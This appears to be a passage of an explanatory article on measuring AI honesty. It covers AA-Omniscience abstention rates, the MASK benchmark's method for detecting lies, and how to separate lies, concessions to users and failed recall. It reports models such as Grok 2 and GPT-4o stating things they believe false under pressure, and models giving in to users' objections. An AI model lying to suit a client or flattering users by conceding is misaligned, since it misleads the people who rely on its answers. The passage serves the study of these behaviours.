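A model can also decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on the questions it didn't get right. The figures below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

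| Model | Answered instead of abstaining |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

A year earlier, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, although both answered 39% of all the questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a lower rate, 26%. The firm has since updated the test, so comparisons across the two years are rough.

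A model could get a low rate just by abstaining a lot. Argon got 48% of all questions right, so it must have answered about 2% wrongly and abstained on the other 50%, which means it was right about 96% of the time when it answered. If it had abstained at random, it could have answered about 96% of the whole test correctly, which is hard to believe when Carbon, a stronger model, got 58% right. Argon must therefore be fairly good at telling which questions it can answer. This is better evidence of self-assessment than Kadavath and colleagues had, though it covers only one kind of question. Other models' high rates don't show that they lack this ability, because they may detect their uncertainty and answer anyway, as benchmark grading usually encourages.

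The rate is also an imperfect measure of guessing without knowledge. It includes cases where a model has stored "Canberra" but replies "Sydney", and it excludes lucky guesses because they are correct.

### Testing a statement against a belief

To find out whether a model is honest, researchers need to know what it holds true as well as what it states. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes with the intent that someone believe it. Their test has 1,500 examples and works in three steps:

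1. Ask about a fact three times in neutral terms. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, ask two indirect questions as well. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
2. Ask for something that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, such as a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass.
3. Have another model identify what each reply asserts, and compare the two.

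The truth of the belief doesn't affect the honesty score. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and writes this in the press statement is honest but inaccurate.

Under pressure, Grok 2 contradicted its belief in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. In many of the other examples, the models evaded the question or had no consistent belief, and none was openly honest in more than 46%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The second correlation may exaggerate the effect of size, because a model without a consistent belief can't be counted as lying, and larger models had consistent beliefs more often.

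Size doesn't determine honesty in newer models either. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports an honesty score of 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for the other models tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2% by shifting its hidden states in a direction associated with honesty. Such a general shift doesn't supply the facts in question, so the model must already have had them from training or the prompt.

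### When a user disagrees

Ren and colleagues deliberately left out prompts that might change a model's belief, such as claims about new evidence. MASK therefore doesn't cover the common situation where a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, the user objects that it's Sydney, and the model gives in. Ren and colleagues do cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues that found models changing their answers to appeal to different audiences.

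Models can change a correct answer even when there is nobody to please. The image models in Li and colleagues' study did this when a text contradicted the picture. A user's objection is also text that contradicts the model's answer, so yielding to it is not necessarily flattery.

It is sometimes reasonable for a model to give in when a user objects. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a 90% probability and "Sydney" 10%, and users are four times as likely to insist on Sydney if it is the capital as if it isn't. The objection changes the odds from 9:1 to 9:4, so the model should still favour Canberra, at 69%. But if it had started with Canberra at 60%, the odds would go from 6:4 to 6:16, and it should switch to Sydney. A fair test must therefore account for how confident the model was and how reliable the user seems.

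A test of how a model responds to objections should include objections to both right and wrong answers. A model that abandons 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones is yielding to objections regardless of whether they are correct. If it instead abandons 5% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, its willingness to reconsider is useful.

### Lie, concession or failed recall

Suppose a model consistently answers "Canberra" to neutral questions about Australia's capital but says in another conversation that the capital is Sydney. Researchers can vary what the client or user wants, then ask in the same conversation, without that pressure, where to send a letter to Australia's parliament.

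| Explanation | What determines the false answer | Where the letter goes |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The aim: it names Melbourne if that suits the client better | Canberra |
| Concession without belief | The user: it names whichever city the user insists on | Canberra |
| Change of mind | The user's claim and the evidence for it | The user's city |
| Failed recall | The wording: it names Sydney whatever anyone wants | Canberra or Sydney, depending on the wording |

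These results are idealized. Once "Sydney" is in the conversation, a model may repeat it just to stay consistent with the text, which would look like a change of mind. A concession is also close to a lie, because the model confirms a claim it holds to be false, although the user already believed it.

The distinction from failed recall matters because Simhi and colleagues call errors on known facts "dishonest", by which they mean that the answer doesn't match the model's knowledge. But some of these errors followed a prompt that told the model to be accurate and gave it no reason to mislead anyone. Such errors aren't lies under Ren and colleagues' definition. Finding "Canberra" in the hidden states wouldn't show that the model was lying, because it could be there whether the model is lying or a late layer overrides the right answer.

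MASK doesn't test for intent directly, but its scenarios are designed so that a false statement would probably mislead someone. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its statements after removing the pressure, and its admissions of lying matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that GPT-4o believed those statements were false. It is weaker evidence of intent, since a model could also recognise an accidental error when it rereads its answer.

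Some apparent lies in MASK may be failures of recall, because a model can answer several neutral questions about a fact correctly and still get it wrong when the prompt changes, as happened in 4% to 14% of Simhi and colleagues' cases. To measure this, researchers could pair each pressure prompt with one of similar length and style that gives no reason to mislead. If a model contradicted its belief on 45% of the pressure prompts and 8% of the matched ones, about 37 percentage points would be due to the pressure.
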